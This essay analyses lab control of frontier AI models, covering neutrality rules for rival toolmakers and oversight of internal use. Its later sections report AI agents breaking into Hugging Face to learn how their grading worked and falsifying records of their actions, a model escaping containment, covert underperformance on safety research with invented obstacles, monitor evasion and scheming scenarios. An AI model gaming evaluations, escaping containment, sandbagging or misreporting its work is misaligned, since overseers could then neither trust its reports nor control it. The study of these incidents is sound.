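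A lab could reply that its product teams work under its security rules and outsiders do not. This is a fair reason to treat them differently, but a carefully vetted engineer from Birch could work under the same rules. Anthropic already vets outside organisations for access to Mythos 5. If safety were Alder's only reason, it should be willing to admit a careful rival on the terms it gives its own product team, or keep that team away from the model too. Admission on those terms would give Birch a choice, though it might decline because Alder could then watch what it was building.

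Employees who want a model kept inside the lab do not necessarily trust their company to decide how to use it. Some of those who spoke to Mills feared that executives would put profits before safety. Their position is closer to demanding restraint than to defending the lab's freedom.

Withholding a lab's best model also harms everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher who criticised the limits in Fable 5, told followers that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity" (Goldman). If a model is dangerous enough, withholding it could be justified despite this harm, but the lab would have to show that the danger comes specifically from access by outsiders.

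### Whether courts and agencies could set the terms

Suppose a judge orders Alder to supply its model to Birch. The order must set a price, how quickly the model responds, and how many requests Birch can send. If it leaves any of these out, Alder can obey it while giving Birch a service too poor to use. If Alder then releases a new version the following month, the judge has to decide whether the order covers it.

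In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Chilson (2025) stressed that the direction and speed of AI development are hard to predict. He said competition would look very different if making models larger stopped producing much better ones. Regulators writing access rules would have to guess how AI will develop and decide which of a lab's exploratory models count as products.

In the case of Model 2, Anthropic said that its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in its models' capabilities. If the company that built the model can't measure the improvement well, a court will struggle to decide whether the version Birch receives is good enough.

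At least one judge has been reluctant to restrict integration in AI. In the US case over Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta refused the government's request to stop Google from favouring its Gemini model in the Chrome browser. He wrote that the court would "not hobble Google's competitiveness by prohibiting self-preferencing of its own GenAI technologies" (ICLE), partly because Google's competitors promoted their own AI in the same way and would have remained free to do so. That objection is weaker against a rule that binds every provider, and the case was about promoting Gemini, not withholding it from rivals.

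The best reply to the whole argument is that a court often doesn't need to invent terms, because it can give Birch the terms Alder's other customers already have. The Italian authority took a similarly simple approach when it ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept competing chatbots off WhatsApp. The European Commission has taken on the harder job of specifying how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that is comparable to what its own services get. So authorities do attempt this kind of work, though neither case required a lab to hand over a frontier model.

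The institutional argument is much stronger for a model that the lab has never sold, since there are no existing terms of sale to copy. Delay also harms both sides because AI develops quickly. A judgment after two years may come too late to save Birch and may concern a model that Alder has already retired.

Many people who would let labs choose their customers still accept some safety oversight, though they disagree about how much the law should require. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the same article, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

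## The view that model providers must treat rivals equally

Alder sets the price that Birch pays for its model, decides how quickly Birch gets answers, and can see from Birch's requests what Birch's customers want. It also competes for those customers. People who favour a neutrality rule want the law to limit what a supplier in this position can do. Most accept that Alder may sell a coding tool. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, object only when a provider uses its control of the model to hold back the companies that depend on it.

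Tom Wheeler formerly chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and broadband networks. Asad Ramzanali works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. In January 2026 the group published *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), the most detailed proposal so far, which includes a draft statute.

### The common-carrier analogy

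A common carrier is a business that must serve everyone on reasonable terms. Ramzanali and Rajan note that English courts have put a similar duty on inns since at least the fourteenth century. The US Congress later applied the idea to railways and telephone companies. In 2003 the law professor Tim Wu proposed a version for broadband, known as net neutrality. A cable company that sells its own television service has a reason to slow a competing streaming service. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that internet providers did block or slow competing voice, file-sharing and video services.

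A lab that sells a coding tool has the same motive as the cable company. But the analogy is weaker on alternatives, because Birch can choose among several labs, while a farmer beside the only railway line had no other way to ship grain. Models also change much faster than railways, so a right to equal access does little for Birch unless it covers new versions.

### Three market failures

Ramzanali and Rajan identify three practices that could harm competition. One is self-preferencing, including favouritism towards companies that a lab has merely invested in. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models among others, so OpenAI gains if Harvey beats other legal start-ups. Ramzanali and Rajan don't show that OpenAI has given Harvey better service.

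A provider can also refuse to supply a competitor or deliberately slow its service. The main example is Windsurf, though Anthropic's motive remains uncertain. In another case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a model developer it had partnered with. Although this case involved a cloud company rather than a lab, it is good evidence that suppliers favour partners when computing power is scarce.

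The remaining practice is using power in one market to win business in another, often by tying (making customers buy one product to get a different one). Ramzanali and Rajan also include exclusive deals in this category, such as Microsoft's former cloud deal with OpenAI.

### Serial monopoly

The usual reply is that no lab stays ahead for long, so none can exploit its customers for long. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that there can be a serial monopoly, in which one provider after another holds a temporary lead and earns monopoly profits while it lasts. They think this could be even riskier for application developers than an ordinary monopoly, because small head starts grow quickly when the technology is changing fast.

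Suppose Alder has the best model from January to April, and a lab called Cedar has it from May to August. Each lab keeps its best model for its own coding tool until the other lab overtakes it. Birch can switch suppliers as often as it likes, but it only gets each model after a better one exists. By the time Birch catches up with Alder Code, some of Birch's customers may have reorganised their work around Alder's tool.

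This is a plausible account of how Birch could lose even in a market where the labs compete hard, but the authors offer little evidence that short leads have done lasting damage to toolmakers. Among the labs themselves, early leads have not lasted. OpenAI's share of spending on model access fell from about half in late 2023 to 27% in 2025. Ramzanali and Rajan add that the lead might stop changing hands if models became better than people at improving models, which could give one lab a lasting monopoly.

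### The draft statute

The draft covers any company that offers a foundation model, meaning a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. It also covers anyone who owns or controls such a company. There is no minimum size, so a start-up with a dozen customers would have the same duties as OpenAI.

The main clause, adapted from the Communications Act of 1934, would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. It applies to prices, including discounts and free trials, and to service quality, including speed, reliability and limits on the number of requests. It also covers access and "version availability", which matters a great deal to Birch if Alder keeps its newest model for Alder Code.

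The draft does not define "similarly situated" or "unreasonable". Alder could presumably give a discount to anyone who buys a million requests a day, but could not reserve a discount for toolmakers in which it owns shares. In *Net Neutrality for AI*, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator explains that a provider could still sell faster and slower tiers of service, as long as it treated everyone within a tier alike. A regulator would have to watch for tiers designed so that only Alder Code could qualify.

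Ramzanali and Rajan clearly want the duty to cover the lab's own uses. They describe the rule as protecting similarly situated "users", including the provider itself, and the draft applies to customers that the provider owns, operates, invests in or has a partnership with. But the draft's main clause protects "customers". If Alder Code were a separate subsidiary that bought access from Alder, the clause would easily apply. If Alder's own employees make Alder Code, Alder could argue that it has no such customer. Changing "customers" to "users" would probably fix this.

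A second clause bans specific practices:

| Banned practice | What Alder could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Bundling the model with a product that isn't needed to provide it | Sell access to its model in a package with accounting software |
| Favouring affiliates when computing is scarce | Slow Birch down during a shortage to keep an affiliated toolmaker fast |
| Charging for switching or for using several models | Bill Birch for moving half its requests to Cedar |
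| Using private business information from an app to compete with it | Study Birch's requests to find its most popular features, then copy them |

Alder also couldn't make access conditional on any of these practices, for example by supplying Birch only if Birch let it use that information.

The ban on bundles seems too broad. Read literally, it would stop Alder from offering an optional package even if customers could also buy the model alone.

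Ramzanali and Wheeler also want to ban labs from using customers' data, or surveillance of customers, to build "copycat products". Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because Alder could say that it thought of a feature independently. It would also matter outside software, since drug companies that use Claude might worry less about Anthropic's own drug programmes if Anthropic could not legally use what it learned from those customers. Ramzanali and Wheeler's ban would cover these companies more clearly than the draft statute, which protects information that comes from a "third-party app" and might not help a drug company whose scientists type questions into Claude.

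Providers would also have to publish their prices, their reasons for denying service and their rules for who gets priority. This would help Birch prove that Alder had overcharged it, but it would also show Cedar what Alder charges.

The exceptions let a provider refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on certain government sanctions and security lists. They also let a provider comply with other laws and protect itself against fraud and security threats. The last exception is mistakenly worded to mean that nothing in the law requires a provider to protect against fraud, when the drafters surely meant that nothing prevents it.

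The proposal makes no exception for customers that train competing models. OpenAI could try to use the law to regain access to Claude, though a court might decide that a rival lab is not in a similar situation to ordinary customers. Ramzanali and Rajan do not seem to regard this as a flaw, since they describe Anthropic's blocking of xAI as an abuse of its position. But the lack of an exception makes the proposal harder to defend than one limited to companies like Birch, because a competing lab could use its access for distillation.

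The authors leave Congress to decide on enforcement. They suggest the FTC, the FCC or a new digital regulator, perhaps with a right for state attorneys general and private companies to sue. They also consider three routes that need no new law, but expect FTC rules to be challenged in court, antitrust cases to proceed slowly against one lab at a time, and voluntary promises to achieve little.

### Duties that apply only to gatekeepers

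In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026), of Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires, propose a narrower rule. It would apply only to providers that evidence shows to be gatekeepers. The title refers to inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. They treat an inference service as "cognitive infrastructure" if it meets three conditions:

- Other companies' products rely on it, and switching would require substantial re-engineering or make the products worse, more expensive or less compliant with regulation.
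- The provider also sells products that compete with its customers' products.
- The provider can put those customers at a disadvantage without raising its prices, for example by slowing their service or withholding features and newer versions.

Birch would only have to show that switching is costly and that Alder can materially raise Birch's costs or reduce the quality of Birch's product, not that Alder's model is an essential facility. Before imposing duties, a regulator would also check whether the provider's model has a lasting lead over close substitutes, and whether the provider has expanded into major products that compete with its customers and influence which services users reach.

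Besanson and Celani expect harm to come mostly from small, persistent disadvantages. They cite economic research suggesting that a dominant company may do best by keeping its rivals "living but not thriving". Alder would still collect Birch's payments and could point to Birch as proof that the market was open, while Alder Code stayed slightly better.

A designated provider would have three duties. It could not give its own products materially better service than it gives similar outside customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. If its model chooses among outside tools or services, it would have to keep records of which ones were eligible, which the model chose and whether a business deal influenced the choice. It would also have to offer similar buyers non-discriminatory terms and resolve disputes quickly.

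To check the first duty, an auditor would compare the same kinds of request, in the same region, under the same load and at the same level of service. Suppose Alder Code gets 95% of its answers within 2 seconds, while Birch gets 95% within 2.4 seconds, which is 20% longer. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating gaps above about 15% that persist over a rolling seven-day period, unless the provider has documented an objective reason. The same test would apply to the share of requests that the provider rejects.

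Some gaps have innocent causes, since Alder Code may run in the same building as the model, which gives its requests less distance to travel. Besanson and Celani would adjust for this and look at the difference that remains. Their proposal describes how to detect unfair treatment, but they report no measurements of real labs, so it is not evidence that unfair treatment occurs. Birch couldn't do the audit alone, because it can time its own requests but not Alder Code's.

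### Applying the rule to the four kinds of withholding

A neutrality rule works best when Alder sells its model to everyone except rivals, because a regulator can compare the terms Birch gets with those other customers get. If Alder refused to sell to Birch because Birch makes a coding tool, the Vanderbilt draft would prohibit that refusal.

If Alder supplies only twelve banks, the result depends on why it chose them. A hospital network that needs to secure its software just as urgently and can protect the model just as well would have a reasonable complaint, though Alder could try to rely on the security exception. A toolmaker that wanted the model to improve its product would have a weaker case, unless one of the chosen banks was using it for the same purpose.

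A delay before release is harder to judge. If Alder Code runs on the new model from March while Birch waits until September, the clause on version availability seems to apply, although Alder could justify a short period of testing. But if Alder's engineers use the new model only to write code for Alder Code, no customer receives a service that Birch lacks. The rule would probably not cover Anthropic's use of Fable 5 to improve Claude Code before launch.

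The draft probably doesn't cover a model that Alder never offers and uses only for research, because such a model has no customers whose treatment could be compared. The draft also defines a foundation model as a component of an information system that is "offered", which seems to exclude a model that outsiders cannot use in any form.

However, the same definition could matter if Alder uses the model to run Alder Code but never sells it, because the model is a component of a product that Alder does offer. If a court also accepted that Alder Code counts as a customer, Birch could argue that Alder was discriminating in version availability. Alder would reply that the law requires equal treatment in the sale of a model, and that it has never sold this one. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's summary applies the rule to providers that "make an API available to external parties". Alder meets that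 description because it sells older models, but the summary doesn't make clear whether Alder must sell the newest one too.

Besanson and Celani's approach has a similar gap. They count withheld features and versions as evidence of a provider's power to discriminate, but their audit compares two groups of users of the same service. If only Alder Code can use the model, an auditor can't measure how much worse Birch's access is.

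A rule that applies only to labs with an API could also encourage a lab to close its API. The lost API revenue would deter the lab less if it started earning more from its own products.

### Enforcement and priority

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator calls its rule "relatively light-touch". The rule is easier to apply than price regulation because the regulator only has to check whether similar customers pay the same, not work out what a model should cost. This check works well for comparing Birch with a hospital but much less well for comparing Birch with Alder Code.

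Suppose customers pay $100 a month for a coding tool, running the model costs Alder $30 per customer, and the toolmaker's other costs are $20. Alder charges every toolmaker, including its own Alder Code, $90 per customer for the model. Birch loses $10 on each customer. Alder Code also loses $10 on paper, but its $90 goes to Alder, so the company as a whole makes $50 per customer. Alder has treated the two tools equally and still made it impossible for Birch to compete. To prevent this, a regulator would have to examine the price itself, which would make the rule more burdensome.

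Labs sometimes have good reasons to give one user priority. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may slow down spammers or refuse criminals, and their tiers let a hospital pay for a faster service. But their ban on favouring affiliates when computing is scarce has no exception for reasonable preferences. A lab could not put an affiliated medical service ahead of Birch in a shortage, even if patients depended on the service, unless one of the general exceptions applied. A reasonableness test would help, but it would also make it easier for labs to excuse favouritism. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and outsiders could not easily have checked whether capacity was the real reason.

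It is also unclear whether a lab could give its researchers priority over its customers. If the rule treated researchers as ordinary users, a lab might have to delay its own experiments when outside demand was high. Ramzanali and Rajan are mainly concerned with applications, so an explicit exemption for research would make sense. But it would also protect a lab that used its best model to design its next coding tool.

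### Separating labs from their customers' markets

Some critics of large technology companies want structural separation, which stops one company from owning several stages of a supply chain. *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists several versions, including one that would keep companies that develop foundation models out of other AI markets. Alder would then have to sell or close Alder Code, leaving it with no coding tool of its own to favour.

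Separation would remove some of the hardest problems with a neutrality rule, because a regulator would not need to compare response times or work out what Alder Code really pays. But it would give up the benefits of integration, such as avoiding two separate markups, and Alder could still favour a toolmaker through an exclusive contract. Brookings supports the Vanderbilt rule rather than a ban on labs making applications, because labs bring special skills to products such as coding tools.

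Separation would not force Alder to release anything. As a model developer, Alder would still be free to design new models, and it could keep its best model for that work.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, makes a similar-sounding proposal for a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the Depression-era law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. It would separate AI models and software from data centres and hardware, as Vanderbilt Law School explains in *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash*. This separation would not help Birch, because Alder and Alder Code would both be on the software side and could stay together. The plan also includes utility-style regulation of foundation models, which could help Birch if it included a duty to serve competitors.

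### Bills in 2026

No bill adopting the Vanderbilt draft appears to have reached Congress or a state legislature in 2026, but states considered so many AI bills that a minor one could have been missed. Ramzanali and Rajan think states could act without Congress, as California did when it passed its own net neutrality law in 2018.

The closest federal bill is the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026), which six senators from both parties introduced on 10 June. It would ban the largest online platforms from favouring their own products in ways that materially harm competition. It would also ban them from withholding platform features that their own competing products use, and from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers. A platform that broke the law could have to pay up to 10% of its US revenue for the period of the violation.

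But the bill would cover only companies with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion and a platform that reaches about a third of Americans over 12 or a third of households. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the companies affected, which leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI. Even for Google, the bill might cover a popular chatbot but not the API that toolmakers buy, because few people use the API directly. The Senate bill also would not require a platform to reveal or license its trade secrets, and a lab would surely cite that provision if someone demanded access to an unreleased model.

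NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, objected in *Congress Shouldn’t Adopt European Economic Failures That Harm Americans* that the bill targets companies for their size and popularity rather than for harm they have caused. The Vanderbilt draft avoids the complaint about size because it covers providers of every size, but it does not require proof of harm either.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has "Nondiscriminatory" in its full title but has a different purpose. Warner's office (2026) says in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* that the act would open up the market for consumer AI agents, which can do tasks such as shopping and booking travel.

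According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a House draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require large developers to give maintainers of important open-source software access to their models, so that the maintainers could find and fix security flaws. The draft does not define access or specify whether it must be free. Birch would benefit only if it maintained such software.

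The House draft could even interfere with a state neutrality law, since it would override state laws on AI development for three years. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI, and a rule about selling access to a model might count as regulating deployment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

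## The view that internal use needs outside oversight

People who want outside oversight worry most about models that a lab uses only for its own research, which a neutrality rule would probably miss. They think a lab can endanger the public as soon as it starts using a powerful model, and perhaps while it is still training one, so a rule that applies only from release comes too late.

### Risks that begin before release

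METR made this argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, most labs' safety policies relied on testing a model before its public release. That approach makes sense for a product that mainly endangers the people who buy it, such as a car or a toy, but a powerful model can harm people who have never used it, even if the lab never sells it.

Thieves could steal the model's weights and use them to do harm. An employee could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the lab's control.

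A lab can end the dangers of internal use by stopping that use, but the weights remain on its servers and could still be stolen. METR therefore asked labs to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid developing models they could not handle safely. At a minimum, it wanted them to test a model for dangerous abilities before many staff began using it.

In the essay, METR also argued on political grounds that if a lab imposes risks on the public, the public deserves to know what the lab is doing about them, and independent experts should check. METR still supported testing before release and accepted that openness can sometimes weaken security.

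Three months later, Stix and colleagues pointed out that other dangerous industries already face rules before they sell anything. In the US, a company that wants to test an unregistered pesticide needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency and must submit the results of earlier toxicity tests. A chemical company that wants to test a new substance on a small market must tell the agency how much it will make and the largest number of people it could expose. The comparison supports the idea of a permit for internal use, but an AI regulator would have a harder job, because toxicologists have established ways to measure toxicity, while tests for whether a model has hidden goals are still quite new.

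### A model that helps to build its successors

Stix and colleagues describe two ways internal use could go badly wrong. One starts when a lab uses its best model to do AI research, including designing and training the next model.

Stix and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year a lab can get the same result with a third of the computing. They then suppose that an internal model speeds up research enough to make the yearly gain ninefold. Two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so efficiency would triple every six months, and the lab would make a year's progress in half the time. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but on their figures progress only doubles in speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year.

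This illustration is not a forecast, but it shows why supervision could get harder. The lab has a reason to replace its AI researcher with a better one as soon as it can, and each replacement may shorten the time until the next. Staff would then have less time to test a model before relying on it to build another.

The danger grows if one of these models is misaligned and hides it. Stix and colleagues define "scheming" as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In their example, a lab tells a model to improve AI research. The model cuts the cost of training by two thirds, so the staff give it more computing power and less supervision. Then it runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its instructions. It finishes more research when it works around these obstacles, and because training rewards finished research, the model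 gets better at avoiding them. Eventually it might interfere with the lab's monitoring or with the training of its own successors.

Even a model with a harmless goal could learn to seek more resources and less interference, because both help with almost any large task. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

Much depends on whether training rewards evasion more than honest work, and on whether staff would notice in time to act. When Stix and colleagues wrote, the evidence for scheming came from controlled experiments in which models schemed rather incompetently. Apollo Research has since published a map of possible routes from automated AI research to a loss of human control, listed in *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts*. The map helps a lab decide where to put safeguards, but it doesn't show how likely each route is.

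### A company that gains power unnoticed

In the other scenario, the model does exactly what the company's leaders want, and the problem is how much they can do with it.

The lab uses its best model to speed up its own research. If most of the gains come from better software, the lab doesn't need to build huge new data centres, so outsiders miss one of the usual signs of progress. They can't test the model through an API either. Meanwhile, the lab gets an AI workforce that it can copy at will and run day and night. Stix and colleagues think such a company could "outcompete any human-based enterprise in virtually any sector".

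They expect the usual checks on a company to weaken at the same time. Regulators may move too slowly to follow what it is doing. Employees lose their leverage when the company hardly needs them. Governments could come to depend on the lab for intelligence analysis or cyber defence, which would give its unelected executives political influence. In the most extreme scenario, a small group uses the model to seize power and needs far fewer human accomplices than earlier plotters did.

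The safety and competition arguments overlap here. Birch complains that Alder Code runs on a model Birch can't buy. In this scenario a drug company, a law firm and a chip designer could all make the same complaint, because Alder could use its private model to enter each of their markets without refusing anyone an existing service. A competition authority looking at sales might not notice until Alder had taken many of those companies' customers, but a safety inspector who knew how far ahead the internal model was could see the problem coming.

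The scenario also weakens part of the case for keeping dangerous models in-house. Fewer people can misuse a model that stays inside the lab, but those who have it gain a greater advantage. A lab's security team might consider a model safe with fifty trusted people, while everyone else might still object to those fifty having it.

The scenario is speculative. The lab's lead has to be large and has to last while the lab enters other industries, and those industries have bottlenecks that a clever model can't simply remove. A new medicine, for example, must still go through trials in people. Internal models also haven't stayed completely secret. Anthropic told the public about Model 2, and employees at two labs told Axios about their worries. But Anthropic chose to make its disclosure, the Axios report depended on anonymous sources, and neither gave outsiders a reliable measure of the gap between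 internal and public models.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In 2025 the argument for oversight rested mostly on predictions and laboratory experiments. The most important evidence since then comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to work in isolation. Because of a mistake in the test, some agents had impossible tasks. These agents began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another.

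OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine what happened next. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

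About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. The main aim was to fool the automated system that scored them. Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

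Two findings matter especially for oversight. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks, so a misunderstanding of the rules doesn't fully explain what they did. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents also falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsifications were small, but a monitoring system that relies on such records could miss something larger.

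The incident looks like the early steps of the scenario in which a model treats rules as obstacles, but not much like the later steps. The agents were trying to get a passing score on a test, and the investigators did not report any plan to gain lasting control of OpenAI.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal-only research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A safety check at release would therefore never have applied to it. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for METR's 2025 argument.

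The break-in is also a problem for proposals that oversight should begin with internal deployment. OpenAI was testing the prototype, not using it to do the company's work, so the model may not have been internally deployed under Kwon and Casper's definition, which separates deployment from development. A rule that took effect only when staff started using a model for their jobs might not have covered the break-in either. METR's essay had warned that models might misbehave during training, and the incident suggests that oversight would have to start at least as early as large-scale testing.

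The investigation had limits. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

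METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. The investigators admitted that they had considered whether a harsh report would discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A reviewer who needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is in a weaker position than an inspector with a legal right to enter. To its credit, OpenAI twice asked the investigators back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they complained about gaps.

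One of them, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, later called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The joint report does not establish that it was the last warning, and OpenAI had another within weeks.

### Pauses and new controls at OpenAI

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause covered training for models meant for deployment, and that OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run.

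OpenAI also introduced automated monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. So up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That is quick for a human team, but the agents in July had worked quickly too. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages.

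Sam Altman said around the same time that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic, by contrast, argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The August measures did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the control meant to shut the model down had failed. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

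Before resuming, OpenAI rebuilt its training environments without a live internet connection and had its strongest models look for weaknesses in them. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, unexpected routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to keep apart. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses, though their variety is less so.

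OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that by November it had a system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release. The first review is the kind of checkpoint METR and Apollo asked for in 2025, though OpenAI carries it out itself.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI went further and argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are hard to write for AI because each new level of ability brings surprises.

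Both sides can cite this record. OpenAI twice stopped expensive work while under heavy commercial pressure, and there is no public sign that a regulator ordered it to. But OpenAI alone decided when each pause should end, and it strengthened its controls after they had failed.

### How well labs can monitor their models

A lab can supervise a model by watching what it does and by reading the reasoning it writes out while working. Two reports from late 2026 suggest that both methods are less reliable than labs want.

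OpenAI published one of them, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, in November. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, one of its models, sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when asked to help with safety research. To test this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. Its responses didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

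The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the tasks. Some safety research sounds sinister out of context. For example, a researcher might train a model to evade monitoring in order to test a monitor. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. So the result may have come from training meant to make the model behave well, and it isn't evidence that the model was trying to gain power.

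The result is still worrying because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Suppose Alder asks its internal model to test whether the next model is safe, and the internal model quietly does a poor job. Alder would then mistake a weak safety test for a strong one. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published the other report in December. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when a tester asks them to. In another experiment, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated containment, and recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

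Fortune notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had already found that a model's visible reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. The institute still values visible reasoning because no other method can yet fully replace it. If that is right, labs are losing some of their best evidence about internal models while giving those models more work.

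### What advocates ask for

Stix and colleagues address their recommendations to the labs rather than to legislators. They want labs to extend their existing safety policies to internal use. Before staff could use a new model, a technical team would test it for scheming and other dangerous abilities and report to a separate board. The board would decide whether the lab could use the model and, if so, which people and AI systems could access it and for what purposes.

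The board could consist of independent experts, or of government officials if models became a matter of national security. Its independence would be important, and Stix and colleagues concede that an external board is no guarantee if the company can overrule or dissolve it. They also want labs to share test results and internal rules with selected government agencies, and to prepare emergency plans with governments in case all other safeguards fail. In return, a government might offer help with energy supplies or protection against spies.

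Charnock and colleagues focus on what information a lab should disclose, and divide it into four categories. The questions below come from their proposal, and the answers for Alder are invented.

| Category | Question for the lab | Alder's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in important areas? | Ours is much better at finding security flaws than the model we sell. |
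| Usage | How long do models work without human direction? | Usually for several hours, and sometimes for days. |
| Safety mitigations | How has the lab tested its safeguards? | We tried to make a model fool our monitors, and it succeeded twice. |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden? | No model may change its own weights. |

Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. A public version of each report would give an outline, while regulators and trusted reviewers would receive the sensitive details.

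Charnock and colleagues pick out four priorities from the long list. A lab should say which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, and what safeguards it has. It should also say what proportion of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, which is directly relevant to the scenario in which a model builds its successors. If people review 90% of the changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, outsiders can see that supervision is declining without learning any technical secrets.

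The proposal is less useful against the scenario in which a company gains power unnoticed. If Alder used a model only to design medicines or plan its entry into new markets, that use would seem to fall outside Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal deployment, which covers work on the lab's own AI. A question about commercial uses would be easy to add, and the answer would probably interest a competition authority more than a safety regulator.

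Neither proposal would do much to explain an incident after it happened. METR has separately asked labs to log cases of misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder reports that METR wants these investigations to establish what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. The Hugging Face investigation was a first attempt at this.

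### What labs have already published

Labs have disclosed more about internal use since Stix and colleagues described its governance as apparently absent. Charnock and colleagues give several examples. Anthropic said it ran a 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview's alignment before letting staff use the model widely, and that staff reported an average fourfold increase in productivity with it. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents and how employees can raise concerns. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, using internal documents and answers from staff.

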